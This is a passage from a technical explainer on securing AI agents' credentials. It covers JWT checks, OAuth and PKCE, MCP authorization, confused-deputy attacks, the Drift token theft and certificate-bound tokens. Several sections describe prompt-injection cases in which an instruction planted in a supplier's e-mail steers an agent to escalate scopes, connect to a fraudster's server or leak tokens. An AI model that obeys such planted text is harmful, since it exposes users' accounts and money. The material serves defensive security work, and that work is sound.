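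Other attacks use genuine tokens. Suppose invoice-agent sends supplier-check a token meant for supplier-check, and supplier-check passes it on to the payments service. The issuer is genuine, the signature matches and the token has not expired, so only the audience check reveals the misuse. DigiNinja's *Authentication Lab*, a set of practice exercises for security testers, includes one that recreates a flaw in the audience check of the Go library jwt-go. The library mishandled an empty list of audiences and could let such a token through if the service had no audience check of its own.

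The audience also matters when an agent signs a JWT to prove its identity to an authorization server. Under OAuth's older rules, a dishonest authorization server could obtain a signed token that an honest one would accept. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, has approved an update that tightens those rules.

An attacker may also present one kind of token as another. An agent can handle several kinds: a JWT from its platform that identifies the workload, an ID token that shows that Alice logged in, and an access token for the payments service. All three have an issuer, a subject and an expiry time. If the payments service accepted ID tokens, proof that Alice had logged in somewhere would serve as permission to spend her money. The "at+jwt" type prevents this, but only if the service checks it. Many older tokens have the type "JWT" or none at all, and a service that demanded a specific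 type would reject them. As a compromise, Sheffer and colleagues suggest that services accept a missing type for these older kinds but reject a wrong one.

### How common are the flaws?

In *Token Time Bomb*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 43 JWT libraries in ten programming languages. Their program generated tokens from a grammar based on the standards, altered them and gave each one to several libraries. If one library accepted a token that another rejected, at least one of them was probably wrong. The program also measured processor and memory use to find tokens that could overload a server.

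They found 31 previously unknown flaws in 17 of the libraries, and 20 of the flaws have numbers in the public CVE catalogue. Of the five types of flaw, three let an attacker bypass authentication and two let an attacker exhaust a server's resources. One flaw let attackers bypass authentication in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run their workloads. The method is good at finding disagreements between libraries, but it could miss a mistake that all of them share, and it doesn't test whether applications built on them check a token's audience or scope. The count therefore probably understates the problem.

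The Hacker News' *Active Exploitation Attempts Target WSO2 API Manager JWT Bypass With Forged Admin* (2026) reported in September that attackers were trying to exploit such a flaw by sending forged administrator tokens to WSO2 API Manager, which companies place in front of their services to control access. A flaw there is especially serious because the services behind such a product often rely on it to check tokens for them.

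### The new best-practice document

The IETF published its first best-practice document for JWTs, RFC 8725, in February 2020. The text by Sheffer and colleagues is a revision meant to replace it. Much of the new material deals with problems that Yang and colleagues found and discussed with the IETF.

The revision adds a requirement that libraries let the payments service tell signed and encrypted tokens apart. Some libraries had treated a token they could decrypt as if they had verified a signature. But anyone can encrypt a message with the service's public key, so successful decryption is no evidence of who wrote it.

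Another new rule deals with a format that spreads a signed message over several JSON fields. An attacker can use this format to build a message in which the library verifies one payload while the application reads a forged one. A JWT contains only letters, digits, dashes, underscores and dots, so the recipient must reject anything with braces or quotation marks.

The revision also recommends limiting how much work a token can create for its recipient. A small compressed token can expand until it fills a server's memory, so recipients should cap the expanded size; one existing library caps it at 250 kilobytes. Tokens encrypted with a password can require a huge number of hash calculations, and for one common setting the revision recommends rejecting tokens that require more than 1.2 million.

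Libraries must now refuse "none" unless the developer explicitly allows it, which was previously only a recommendation. The audience rule is also stricter. The 2020 text required a token to have an audience if its issuer served more than one application, and the revision extends this to issuers that may do so in future. In a review for the IESG, *Ketan Talaulikar's No Objection on draft-ietf-oauth-rfc8725bis-07*, Talaulikar (2026) objected that this describes almost any issuer, so the condition is effectively always true, but the clause stayed in. This is probably good for agents, since they tend to call many services and an issuer can't easily predict which ones.

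Version 10 of the revision was published on 21 August 2026, after the IESG's review. It still appears to be an Internet-Draft in early December, so the 2020 document formally remains in force. The revision depends on another draft, which deprecates "none", and a document normally isn't published as an RFC until the drafts it depends on are ready. Developers have little reason to wait, because a service that follows the stricter rules will still accept properly made access tokens.

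### What a valid signature proves

If all the payments service's checks succeed and the authorization server's private key hasn't leaked, these statements came from the authorization server and nobody has changed them since.

The checks in the table do not prove that the token's statements are true. The authorization server may have registered the wrong program as invoice-agent, or Alice's account may belong to someone who stole her identity. The checks also do not prove that the sender is the program named in the token, because an ordinary access token is a bearer token. The statements may also be out of date. If Alice withdraws her approval at 10:01, her token will still pass every check until 10:05 unless the service has another way to detect the change.

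The signature covers the permission "payments.create" but not the payment order itself. The amount of €480 and the supplier's account number are in the request that invoice-agent sends with the token. So the token can help show that the agent had permission to pay, but not which payment it ordered.

### Claims about models, prompts and tasks

A payments service might want to know more about an agent than its name. Issuers can add their own claims to a token, such as the language model's name, a hash of the developer's standing instructions or a task description like "pay one supplier bill". Kasselman and colleagues expect access tokens to carry such extra information, including evidence about the agent's software and environment.

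The payments service can't check the token's claims about the agent. Suppose the token names a particular model. The authorization server probably learned this from a form that the developer filled in or from a configuration file, and neither shows whether the company that runs the model has since replaced it. A signature makes the issuer answerable for the claim, which matters if the issuer has a reputation or a contract to lose, but it doesn't help the issuer know what is running.

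A hash of the instructions lets an auditor check the developer's copy later, but the payments service can't see which text the program sent to the model. The hash also covers only what existed when the issuer made the token. The supplier's e-mail enters the context afterwards, so an instruction planted in it can change what the agent does while the hash stays correct. A claim about the task has a similar weakness, since it records only what the agent was supposed to do.

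Issuers also have no agreed vocabulary for such claims. One might write "model" and another "llm_version", and Kasselman and colleagues don't register any new names. By default under the 2015 standard, a recipient ignores claims it doesn't understand. Suppose the authorization server adds "max_amount": 480 to Alice's token. A payments service that doesn't recognize max_amount will accept the token and allow a payment of €4,800. The header has a field for listing extensions that the recipient must understand, but the claims have no equivalent. Until issuers and services agree on the names, an issuer can't rely on a claim it has invented to restrict an agent.

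### Self-contained or opaque tokens

Extra claims also reduce privacy. Every service and proxy that handles the decoded request can read the token, and so can anyone who finds it in a log. For this reason, Y-Security's *Testing JSON Web Tokens* (2024), a guide for security testers, recommends checking the claims for sensitive data. A description of Alice's task could reveal a lot about her business to a service that only needs to check whether she may pay.

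Issuers can encrypt the token, which gives it five parts instead of three. This hides the claims from proxies and from people who find the token in a log, but the service that decrypts it still sees every claim. Encryption also adds more keys to manage.

The alternative is an opaque token, a random string that the payments service cannot interpret. The service sends the string to the authorization server, which reports whether the token is active and supplies the details the service needs. This lookup is called introspection in OAuth.

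| | Self-contained JWT | Opaque token |
|---|---|---|
| How the service checks it | With the issuer's public key, on its own machine | By asking the authorization server |
| If the authorization server is down | Checks continue while the service has the key | Checks fail, except for saved answers |
| What a reader of the token learns | All the claims, unless the issuer encrypts them | Nothing |
| What the authorization server learns | Nothing about individual uses | When and where the agent uses the token |
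| After Alice withdraws approval | Normally valid until it expires | Invalid at the next lookup |

Kasselman and colleagues support both kinds of token, but prefer opaque tokens where a service should see as few claims as possible. Opaque tokens can also reduce privacy, however, because they let the authorization server build up a record of what the agent does.

Self-contained tokens make most sense for frequent, low-risk requests, such as reading a list of bills, where looking up the token each time would add load and delay. The issuer can limit the damage from a leak by keeping them short-lived. *JWT-AT claim set (RFC 9068)*, oid4pay's documentation for a service that issues payment tokens to agents, sets the token lifetime at 300 seconds.

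For the payment itself, an opaque token is probably the better choice. The extra lookup adds little to the time the agent takes, and it lets the authorization server refuse just before the money moves. The payments service has to make a fresh lookup for each payment, because if it reuses saved answers, it may accept a token that has since been revoked.

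## OAuth 2.0: how an agent obtains permission

The payments service can check an access token thoroughly, but it still has to trust the authorization server's decision to issue it. OAuth 2.0 specifies how the server makes that decision, usually by asking the user. The main specification, RFC 6749, defines four roles.

| Role | What it does | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Can grant access to the account | Alice |
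| Client | Asks for access and uses it | Invoice-agent |
| Authorization server | Identifies the user, asks for approval and issues tokens | login.payments.example |
| Resource server | Holds the account and checks the tokens | The payments service |

OAuth treats invoice-agent as a single client and gives its language model no separate role. Alice's permission therefore covers any call the program makes within the granted scope, whatever text led the model to choose that call.

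The authorization server needs identifying information about a client before it can request Alice's approval for it. Traditionally, a developer registers the program by hand, and the server assigns it a client ID and records its redirect URIs, the addresses to which the server may send users back. A program that runs on its operator's own server can keep a secret or a private key to prove its identity, which makes it a confidential client. A program on Alice's laptop is normally a public client, because anyone with a copy could extract a secret built into it.

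### The authorization code flow with PKCE

When a user can approve the request, the client should use the authorization code flow. The flow has an important extension, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The client generates a random secret v, the verifier, and at first reveals only its hash, the challenge c:

c = base64url(SHA-256(v))

A typical verifier consists of 32 random bytes, or 43 characters in base64url. Alice's approval then goes like this:

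1. Invoice-agent's program generates v, computes c and picks another random value, called state.
2. It sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with its client ID, a redirect URI, the scope "payments.create", the state and c.
3. Alice logs in and approves the request. She types her password on the authorization server's page, so invoice-agent never sees it.
4. The server generates a single-use authorization code, stores c with it, and sends the browser back to the redirect URI with the code and the state.
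5. The program checks that the state matches its own. It then sends the code and v straight to the authorization server, without going through the browser.
6. The server checks that it issued this code to this client, that nobody has used it, and that base64url(SHA-256(v)) equals c. If so, it issues the access token.

The flow uses a code because data sent through the browser can leak. URLs end up in browser history and proxy logs, and on some phones another app can register to receive the same redirect.

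A thief who copies Alice's code before invoice-agent has used it can't redeem it without v. Even if he learned c from the original request, he would have to find an input with that SHA-256 hash, which nobody can do in practice.

The thief might instead start his own session with invoice-agent and replace the code he receives with Alice's, hoping invoice-agent will redeem it and give him access to her account. A client secret doesn't prevent this, because the genuine client makes the request. With PKCE, invoice-agent sends the verifier from the thief's session, which doesn't match the challenge stored with Alice's code, so the server refuses the request.

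In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), the IETF's current security advice on OAuth, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) require PKCE for public clients and recommend it for confidential ones. They note that an attacker who can change the challenge in Alice's request and then capture her code can still get the code redeemed in his own session. The attack is complicated, but it's a reason to keep codes from leaking even with PKCE. PKCE also protects only the code, and the access token issued in exchange for it is still normally a bearer token.

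### Agents that act in their own right

Suppose supplier-check reads a public company register every night to update its records. No user has asked for this, so the agent needs permission of its own.

With the client credentials grant, supplier-check contacts the register's authorization server directly, proves its identity and receives an access token. There is no browser or consent page, and an administrator decides beforehand what the agent may do. The agent could prove its identity with a shared secret, but Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend mutual TLS or a signed JWT, because the server then has no copy of the agent's secret that a thief could steal.

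The JWT grant, from RFC 7523, is useful when the agent already has an identity somewhere else, because nobody has to create another secret for the register. Supplier-check presents a JWT signed by an issuer that the register's authorization server trusts, such as the identity system of the company that runs the agent. The iss claim names the issuer, sub names supplier-check, and aud names the authorization server. The server checks the JWT and issues an access token.

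The sub claim can also name a person, who doesn't have to be present. If the register's server accepts any subject from the company, someone who steals the company's signing key can obtain tokens for any of its employees. The server should therefore limit which subjects each issuer may name.

RFC 6749 has two other grants that agents should avoid. In the password grant, Alice gives her password to the client, which exchanges it for a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues ban this grant because even an honest client adds another place the password can leak from, and because users get into the habit of typing it on the wrong pages. They also advise against the implicit grant in nearly all cases, since it sends the access token itself through the browser.

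### What researchers have proved about OAuth

In 2016, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, built a mathematical model of browsers, clients, authorization servers and attackers. An attacker in the model can send anything that he can work out from the messages he has seen, and he can take over other parties. The researchers set out to prove three properties:

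- Authorization: an attacker can't get at a user's data through an honest client.
- Authentication: an attacker can't log in to an honest client as somebody else. Many websites use OAuth for login, although its designers intended it for access.
- Session integrity: a client gains access only after the user has started the process, and it doesn't end up with another person's account.

These properties can hold only if certain other parties are honest. For instance, nobody can protect Alice's account if the attacker runs her authorization server or controls her browser. While trying to prove these properties, Fett and colleagues found four attacks.

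| Attack | What goes wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 307 redirect | The authorization server sends the browser back with HTTP code 307, so the browser repeats the login form, including the password, to a malicious client | Use code 303, which drops the form |
| Mix-up | The client sends an honest server's code to the attacker's server | Name the authorization server in the response, and have the client check it |
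| State leak | A link on the client's page reveals the state value to the attacker, who can then log the user in under his own identity | Use each state value once, and limit what the browser reveals about the previous page |
| Naive session integrity | The client guesses from the redirect address which server the user chose, and the attacker can pick that address | Record the user's choice at the start |

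They confirmed the attacks on real software, including an Apache web server module and the New York Times website.

The mix-up attack is the most relevant to agents because it needs a client that uses several authorization servers, at least one of them dishonest. Suppose invoice-agent starts a login at a fraudster's authorization server. That server redirects Alice's browser to login.payments.example, where she approves what looks like a normal request. Invoice-agent still treats the resulting code as coming from the fraudster's server, so it sends the code there. PKCE doesn't help, because invoice-agent sends the verifier along with the code. If invoice-agent is a public client, the fraudster can redeem both for a token to Alice's account.

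Fett and colleagues proved that OAuth has all three properties once the fixes are in place. The proof also assumes that OAuth addresses use HTTPS, that each login gets a new state value, and that honest sites don't run hostile scripts or forward browsers to whatever address a stranger supplies.

The model leaves out expiry, refresh tokens and revocation. It also gives every client full access to the user's data, so the proof doesn't show that scopes limit what a client can do. For agents, the biggest limitation is probably the requirement that the client be honest, meaning that it does only what the protocol prescribes. If a planted instruction makes invoice-agent forward Alice's bank statements to a stranger, invoice-agent is no longer honest in this sense, even though nobody has broken into it, and the proof no longer applies.

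Lodderstedt and colleagues consider a wider range of attackers than the 2016 proof did, adding those who can read the request or the response as it passes through the browser and those who have obtained an access token. They require a defence against mix-up whenever a client can use more than one authorization server, and they require servers to compare redirect URIs character by character, except for port numbers on the user's own machine. But their list of attackers doesn't include someone who steers a genuine client through the text it reads. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), which is still a working-group draft, extends the advice to cover threats that researchers have discovered since.

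OAuth 2.1 is meant to combine the core rules and most of this advice in one specification. It makes PKCE a normal part of the code flow and drops the password and implicit grants. It was still an Internet-Draft in July 2026, so "OAuth 2.1 compliant" means that a product follows some version of the draft. Developers can get most of the benefit today by implementing OAuth 2.0 and following RFC 9700.

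### A first connection through the Model Context Protocol

The most prominent use of OAuth for agents is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP gives agents a common way to call tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client inside the agent's program calls them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, reports that the original design had no authentication.

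The Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization* rules (2026), dated 28 July, define the MCP server as an OAuth resource server and the MCP client as an OAuth client. The rules build on version 13 of the OAuth 2.1 draft. Authorization is optional, but web-based MCP servers that use it should follow them.

Suppose the payments service offers an MCP server at mcp.payments.example, and invoice-agent has never used it. The first connection goes roughly as follows:

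1. Invoice-agent's program sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with HTTP code 401, and its reply contains the address of a metadata document and the scope that the request needs.
2. The program fetches the document, which lists one or more authorization servers.
3. It picks one and fetches that server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens.
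4. It sends Alice's browser to the login address with a PKCE challenge and a resource parameter, which names mcp.payments.example as the place where it will use the token. Its client ID is the web address of a public document that describes invoice-agent.
5. The authorization server fetches that document and checks the redirect URI against it.
6. Alice logs in, sees invoice-agent's name and the access it wants, and approves.
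7. The browser returns with a code and usually the authorization server's name. The program compares the name with the one it recorded earlier.
8. The program exchanges the code and the verifier for an access token, and names mcp.payments.example again.
9. The MCP server accepts the token only if the authorization server issued it for mcp.payments.example.

In step 3, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the program to reject metadata that names a different issuer from the one it was looking for. Otherwise the fraudster's server could call itself login.payments.example. The program must also stop if the metadata doesn't list support for PKCE.

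Step 7 defends against mix-up attacks. The comparison is strict, so even an extra slash at the end makes the check fail. But the specification says only that authorization servers "should" send their name, and a client proceeds without it if the server hasn't advertised that it sends one. The specification's editors expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision. Until then, an agent that connects to many servers is only partly protected against an attack that researchers published ten years ago.

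### What discovery can't establish

The checks show that the documents are consistent with each other and that the token goes to the server the program selected, but not that the program selected the right server. If a planted instruction sends invoice-agent to a fraudster's MCP server, the fraudster can publish consistent documents and every check will succeed. An operator can prevent this by keeping a list of approved MCP servers that the model can't change.

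Discovery also makes the agent's program fetch addresses that a stranger has supplied. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a malicious MCP server that returns an internal address instead of the address of its metadata. One such internal address is 169.254.169.254, from which many cloud machines can fetch their own credentials. The attacker can't reach that address from outside, but invoice-agent's program may be able to, and its error messages could then pass the contents back to the attacker. The program should refuse to fetch internal addresses, including any it is redirected to.

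In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a real example of this kind of danger, CVE-2025-6514. The flaw was in mcp-remote, a program that connects agent software on a user's computer to remote MCP servers. During discovery, a malicious server could supply a login address with commands hidden in it, and Windows could run them when mcp-remote tried to open the address in a browser. The attack worked before the user had logged in or approved anything, so OAuth's protections for codes and tokens did not prevent it.

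### How does the authorization server know the agent?

An agent may connect to a service whose developers have never heard of it. Manual registration isn't realistic at this scale because every client would have to register with every authorization server, as the Model Context Protocol's developers point out.

MCP used to rely on dynamic registration, in which a program sends its details to the authorization server and immediately gets a client ID. This is convenient, but South argues that it fills servers with anonymous clients. Dynamic registration also makes clients hard to manage. GitLab's development plan, *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, calls for a way to revoke a client without searching through many nearly identical entries.

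The July 2026 rules therefore deprecate dynamic registration in favour of the public document in step 4. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), invoice-agent's document could look like this:

```
{"client_id":"https://invoice-agent.example/client.json",
 "client_name":"Invoice Agent",
 "redirect_uris":["https://invoice-agent.example/callback"]}
```

The client_id in the document must exactly match the document's address. A fraudster can copy the name "Invoice Agent" but can't publish their own redirect URI at invoice-agent.example, so the authorization code goes to the genuine site. An authorization server can accept any such address or only those from domains it trusts.

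The method works much less well for a program on Alice's computer. Its redirect URI is typically "localhost", which refers to the computer itself, and any other program running there can listen at that address. A malicious program could use invoice-agent's client ID, start its own flow with its own PKCE verifier, and collect the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that the client's metadata document can't prevent this by itself. The authorization server must show Alice the redirect address and should add a warning, but few users would know what to do with a warning about localhost.

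A hosted agent can offer stronger proof of its identity by listing a public key in its document and signing its token requests, though this is optional. Even then, the domain shows only who publishes the agent, not whether it is competent or safe. The mechanism is also unfinished. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) is a working-group draft whose second revision was published in July, and the MCP rules still cite the original version.

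### Why an MCP server must not forward a token

An MCP server often relies on other services. Suppose a third company runs an MCP server called accounts-bridge, which lets agents use the payments service and several banks. In the simplest design, when invoice-agent calls accounts-bridge with a token, accounts-bridge would pass that token on to the payments service.

The MCP rules forbid this. If the token's audience is the payments service, accounts-bridge should have rejected it. If the audience is any other service, the payments service can accept the token only by skipping the audience check, which leaves it open to tokens stolen from other services.

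Forwarding tokens also makes the logs unreliable. The payments service receives a token that belongs to invoice-agent, but the request comes from accounts-bridge, which may have changed it. If accounts-bridge doesn't check the tokens it forwards, someone with a stolen token can hide the origin of their requests by sending them through accounts-bridge.

Accounts-bridge should instead act as an OAuth client itself and get a separate token from the payments service's authorization server. It can either send Alice through another consent page or use token exchange, which lets a service swap one token for another. South notes that MCP hasn't fully standardised this second step, and that developers often build their own solutions.

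### How a proxy can reuse an old consent

A separate token creates a danger of its own. The payments service's authorization server knows accounts-bridge as one client, with one client ID, however many agents use it. Suppose Alice has approved accounts-bridge once, and the authorization server has left a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker can exploit this if accounts-bridge lets any program register:

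1. He registers his own program with accounts-bridge and gives a redirect URI on his own site.
2. He sends Alice a link that starts an authorization request for his program.
3. Alice clicks it. Accounts-bridge forwards her browser to the payments service's authorization server under its own client ID.
4. The authorization server finds the cookie, skips the consent page and returns a code to accounts-bridge.
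5. Accounts-bridge exchanges that code for a token, generates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's redirect URI.
6. The attacker exchanges this second code for a token to accounts-bridge, and can now use Alice's payments account through it.

Alice approved accounts-bridge for invoice-agent, but the attacker benefited. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with legitimate authority uses that authority on behalf of the wrong party. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker started the request himself and so has the right verifier.

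To fix this, accounts-bridge must show its own consent page before step 3, listing the name of the requesting program, the access requested and the address that will receive the code. It must store Alice's answer separately for each program. It must also wait until Alice approves before it sets the cookie that tracks the request, or an attacker may be able to skip the new page too.

Dissanayaka (2026) says in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that lessons from confused deputies and from mistakes about a token's audience shaped the July 2026 revision. The revision makes the safe design clearer, but Alice can't see from outside whether accounts-bridge follows it.

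### How many MCP servers use OAuth?

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 53% of about 5,200 MCP servers rely on static keys and only 8.5% use OAuth. These are the most widely repeated figures. Astrix, which sells tools for managing agents' credentials, published the report in October 2025.

Skverer's team found 5,205 repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and downloaded their README files, which explain how to install and use a program. The team then used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in each file. They didn't run the servers or examine their code.

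| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that need credentials | 88% |
| Rely on static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Credential type unknown | 26.4% |
| API keys that servers take from environment variables | 79% |

These numbers are imprecise. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,700. The "unknown" group is three times as large as the OAuth group, so the true share of OAuth could be much higher. The sample also favours popular repositories.

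A low share of OAuth may be consistent with the MCP rules. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and exchange messages with the agent directly instead of over the web. Under the rules, such servers should take credentials from their environment. Skverer's figures don't separate local servers from remote ones, and they partly reflect how servers log in to the services behind them. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that some of those services don't support OAuth, so an MCP server for them has to ask for an API key. Still, Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents.

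A smaller and less well documented survey, *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, looked at servers from MCP's official registry and elsewhere. It found no authentication on 214 (41%), and 156 of those let anyone call their tools. Some of these servers may offer only public information and so not need a login. The survey counts API keys, bearer tokens and OAuth together, so it can't show whether OAuth has become more common since October 2025.

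The preference for static keys extends beyond MCP. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that administrators can use an API key to connect three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. Okta sells identity products, and its figure shows what the plugins allow, not what customers choose. Most agents probably still use static keys for at least some services, but nobody appears to have measured how many remote MCP servers correctly follow the July 2026 rules.

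### Approving actions that the agent hasn't chosen yet

Even with a perfect implementation, Alice has to approve a scope before the model has chosen any actions. In an ordinary app, approval usually follows a specific click, such as "import my contacts". South considers this a major difference, because an agent has to infer from everyday language, or even a scanned bill, how much authority the user meant to give.

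Under MCP's rules, the client chooses scopes based on information from the MCP server, not on Alice's instruction. It requests the scopes listed in the server's refusal. If the refusal lists none, it requests every scope in the server's metadata, which is supposed to list only the basic ones. Clients should request no more than they need, but the server's developers largely determine how narrow a request can be.

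An agent can also gain access gradually. Suppose invoice-agent already has permission to read bills, and the model calls a tool that makes payments. The MCP server rejects the call with a 403 error that lists the missing scope. The program should then ask Alice for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so that earlier tasks keep working. Over a few weeks, invoice-agent may collect most of the permissions the service offers, although each task needed only one or two.

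A planted instruction can trigger this process. If a line in the supplier's e-mail leads the model to pick a tool that changes payees, the genuine authorization server sends Alice a consent request on behalf of the genuine invoice-agent. The request won't mention the e-mail. She can refuse, but only if she realises that paying a bill shouldn't require this permission.

### Too many requests

Some users click "allow" without reading, and asking for narrower permissions more often would make this worse. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply. Approving broad access in advance would reduce the number of requests, but it gives an agent more access than it needs. OAuth has no setting that resolves this conflict.

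Companies can make some of these decisions for their users. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an MCP extension, released in June 2026, that lets a company's identity provider, the system its employees log in to, grant access to approved MCP servers without a separate consent page for each one. This probably makes sense at work, where the company owns the data and an administrator has time to assess each server. However, one careless decision then affects every employee, and a small firm like Alice's may have no such administrator.

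### Renewing access while the user is away

Access tokens should expire quickly, but an agent's task may take days. OAuth handles this with refresh tokens, which the authorization server can issue alongside access tokens. The client later exchanges the refresh token for a new access token without involving the user.

If Alice approves invoice-agent on Monday, it can still use its refresh token to get new access tokens on Thursday while she is asleep. The authorization server checks that the refresh token is valid and comes from the right client. It normally doesn't check whether the task is finished or whether the agent still does what Alice wanted. Giving access tokens a five-minute lifetime limits the damage if one leaks, but it does little to limit an agent that can keep getting new ones for months.

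Refresh tokens are also valuable to thieves. For public clients, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the authorization server either to tie the refresh token to a key that the client holds or to replace the token at every use. If the server replaces tokens, an attempt to reuse an old one suggests theft, and the server can cancel the access. But if two copies of invoice-agent share a refresh token and both try to renew at the same time, the server may treat the second request as theft and cut off both copies. To avoid this, the operator should let one process handle renewals for all the copies.

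An MCP client may not get a refresh token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. Without one, invoice-agent has to stop when its access token expires and wait for Alice to log in again. That may be preferable for a payment, but it would mostly be a nuisance for a task that only reads bills overnight, and the operator may be tempted to replace OAuth with an API key that never expires.

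## Stolen tokens and proof of possession

Anyone who steals a copy of a bearer token or an API key can use it. In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. Drift's seller, Salesloft, held the tokens because Drift needed access to those companies' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records.

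### The Drift theft

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, where they downloaded code and looked for secrets. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was still unclear how they got into the GitHub account.

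From 8 to 18 August the attackers used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts for records of support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's e-mail integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

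Cloudflare (2025), a network company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

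Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, but by early September only 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the attackers copied its data. Google revoked the e-mail tokens after confirming on 28 August that the attackers had those too. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

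None of these reports describes manipulation of Drift's language model. The attackers needed only the tokens, which worked from rented cloud servers and the anonymity network Tor. Salesloft later told customers to treat any successful Drift login from an address outside its published list as suspicious. If Salesforce had required proof that the sender held Drift's private key, the tokens alone would have been useless. But the attackers were inside the environment that held the tokens, and they could probably have copied an ordinary key file too. Requiring this proof would have helped most if the key had been stored in hardware that never releases it.

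### Why agents are more exposed

*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents make token theft much more dangerous. An agent may run for days and make hundreds of calls to many services, so it uses more tokens in more places. If it hands work to other agents, each step may create another token. Misuse is also harder to notice, because a thief's automated requests look much like the agent's own. Krishnan and colleagues argue for their own solution and don't measure how often such thefts happen, but the reasoning seems sound.

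Tokens also accumulate on users' computers. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reported in September that data collected by infostealers, malware that copies saved credentials, includes API keys as well as session tokens for AI services. A session token shows that the user has already logged in, so a thief who replays it can skip the password and any second check.

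A token can also leak through the model's context. A developer may put a key in the standing instructions, or an error message may repeat a request and its token. Once the token is in the context, the program sends it to the model on every round and may save it in a transcript. A planted instruction could then lead the model to include the token in a web address or an e-mail.

### Adding credentials after the model has chosen

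Kasselman and colleagues extend their ban on showing credentials to the model to those that tools and services need. An operator can enforce this with a vault, which stores the credentials, and a gateway, which adds them to outgoing requests. Alice's payment would then go like this:

1. The model's output picks the payment tool and gives the supplier's account number and the amount, €480. It contains no credential.
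2. Invoice-agent's program sends these details to the gateway, a separate process.
3. The gateway checks that invoice-agent may use this tool, and fetches Alice's token for the payments service from the vault.
4. It adds the token and any proof, and sends the request to the payments service.
5. It removes any credentials from the reply and returns the rest to the program.

The gateway must tie each credential to a fixed destination. If it attached Alice's token to requests for any address the model chose, a planted instruction could cause the gateway to send the token to a fraudster. The model must also have no other way to reach the vault, such as a tool that runs commands on the same machine.

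Keeping tokens in a vault concentrates the risk of theft. Drift also kept its tokens outside any model's context, and one break-in exposed hundreds of companies. This is a good reason to make tokens useless without a private key.

### Certificate-bound tokens

The simplest way to do this uses the agent's TLS certificate. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), specify how an authorization server records a certificate in a token. Invoice-agent requests its token over mutual TLS. The server computes the certificate's SHA-256 hash, called a thumbprint, and adds it to the token in a confirmation claim, cnf:

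```
"cnf":{"x5t#S256":"bwcK0esc3ACC3DB2Y5_lESsXE8o9ltc05O89jdN-dg2"}
```

When invoice-agent later connects to the payments service, it uses the same certificate. The service hashes the certificate from the handshake and rejects the token if the hash doesn't match the thumbprint tied to the token. A thief can copy the certificate, which isn't secret, but can't complete the handshake without the matching private key. With an opaque token, the authorization server supplies the thumbprint when the service looks the token up.

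The payments service checks only that the same key is in use, so it doesn't need to trust whoever issued the certificate, and invoice-agent can sign its own. Binding tokens this way therefore doesn't depend on public certificate authorities, which are about to stop issuing client certificates.

But the service has to ask for the certificate during the handshake, before it has seen the token, so it must either require certificates from everyone or use a separate address for clients that have them. An agent's tokens also stop working when it renews its certificate, because the new certificate has a different hash. With hourly certificates and five-minute tokens, the agent only has to fetch a new token slightly early. Losing a refresh token this way is more serious. If the agent is a public client, the authorization server should tie its refresh token to the certificate too, and the agent could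 then lose access while Alice is asleep.

If TLS ends at a proxy, the operator has to find a secure way to pass on the certificate's details, because Campbell and colleagues do not specify one in their standard.

### DPoP

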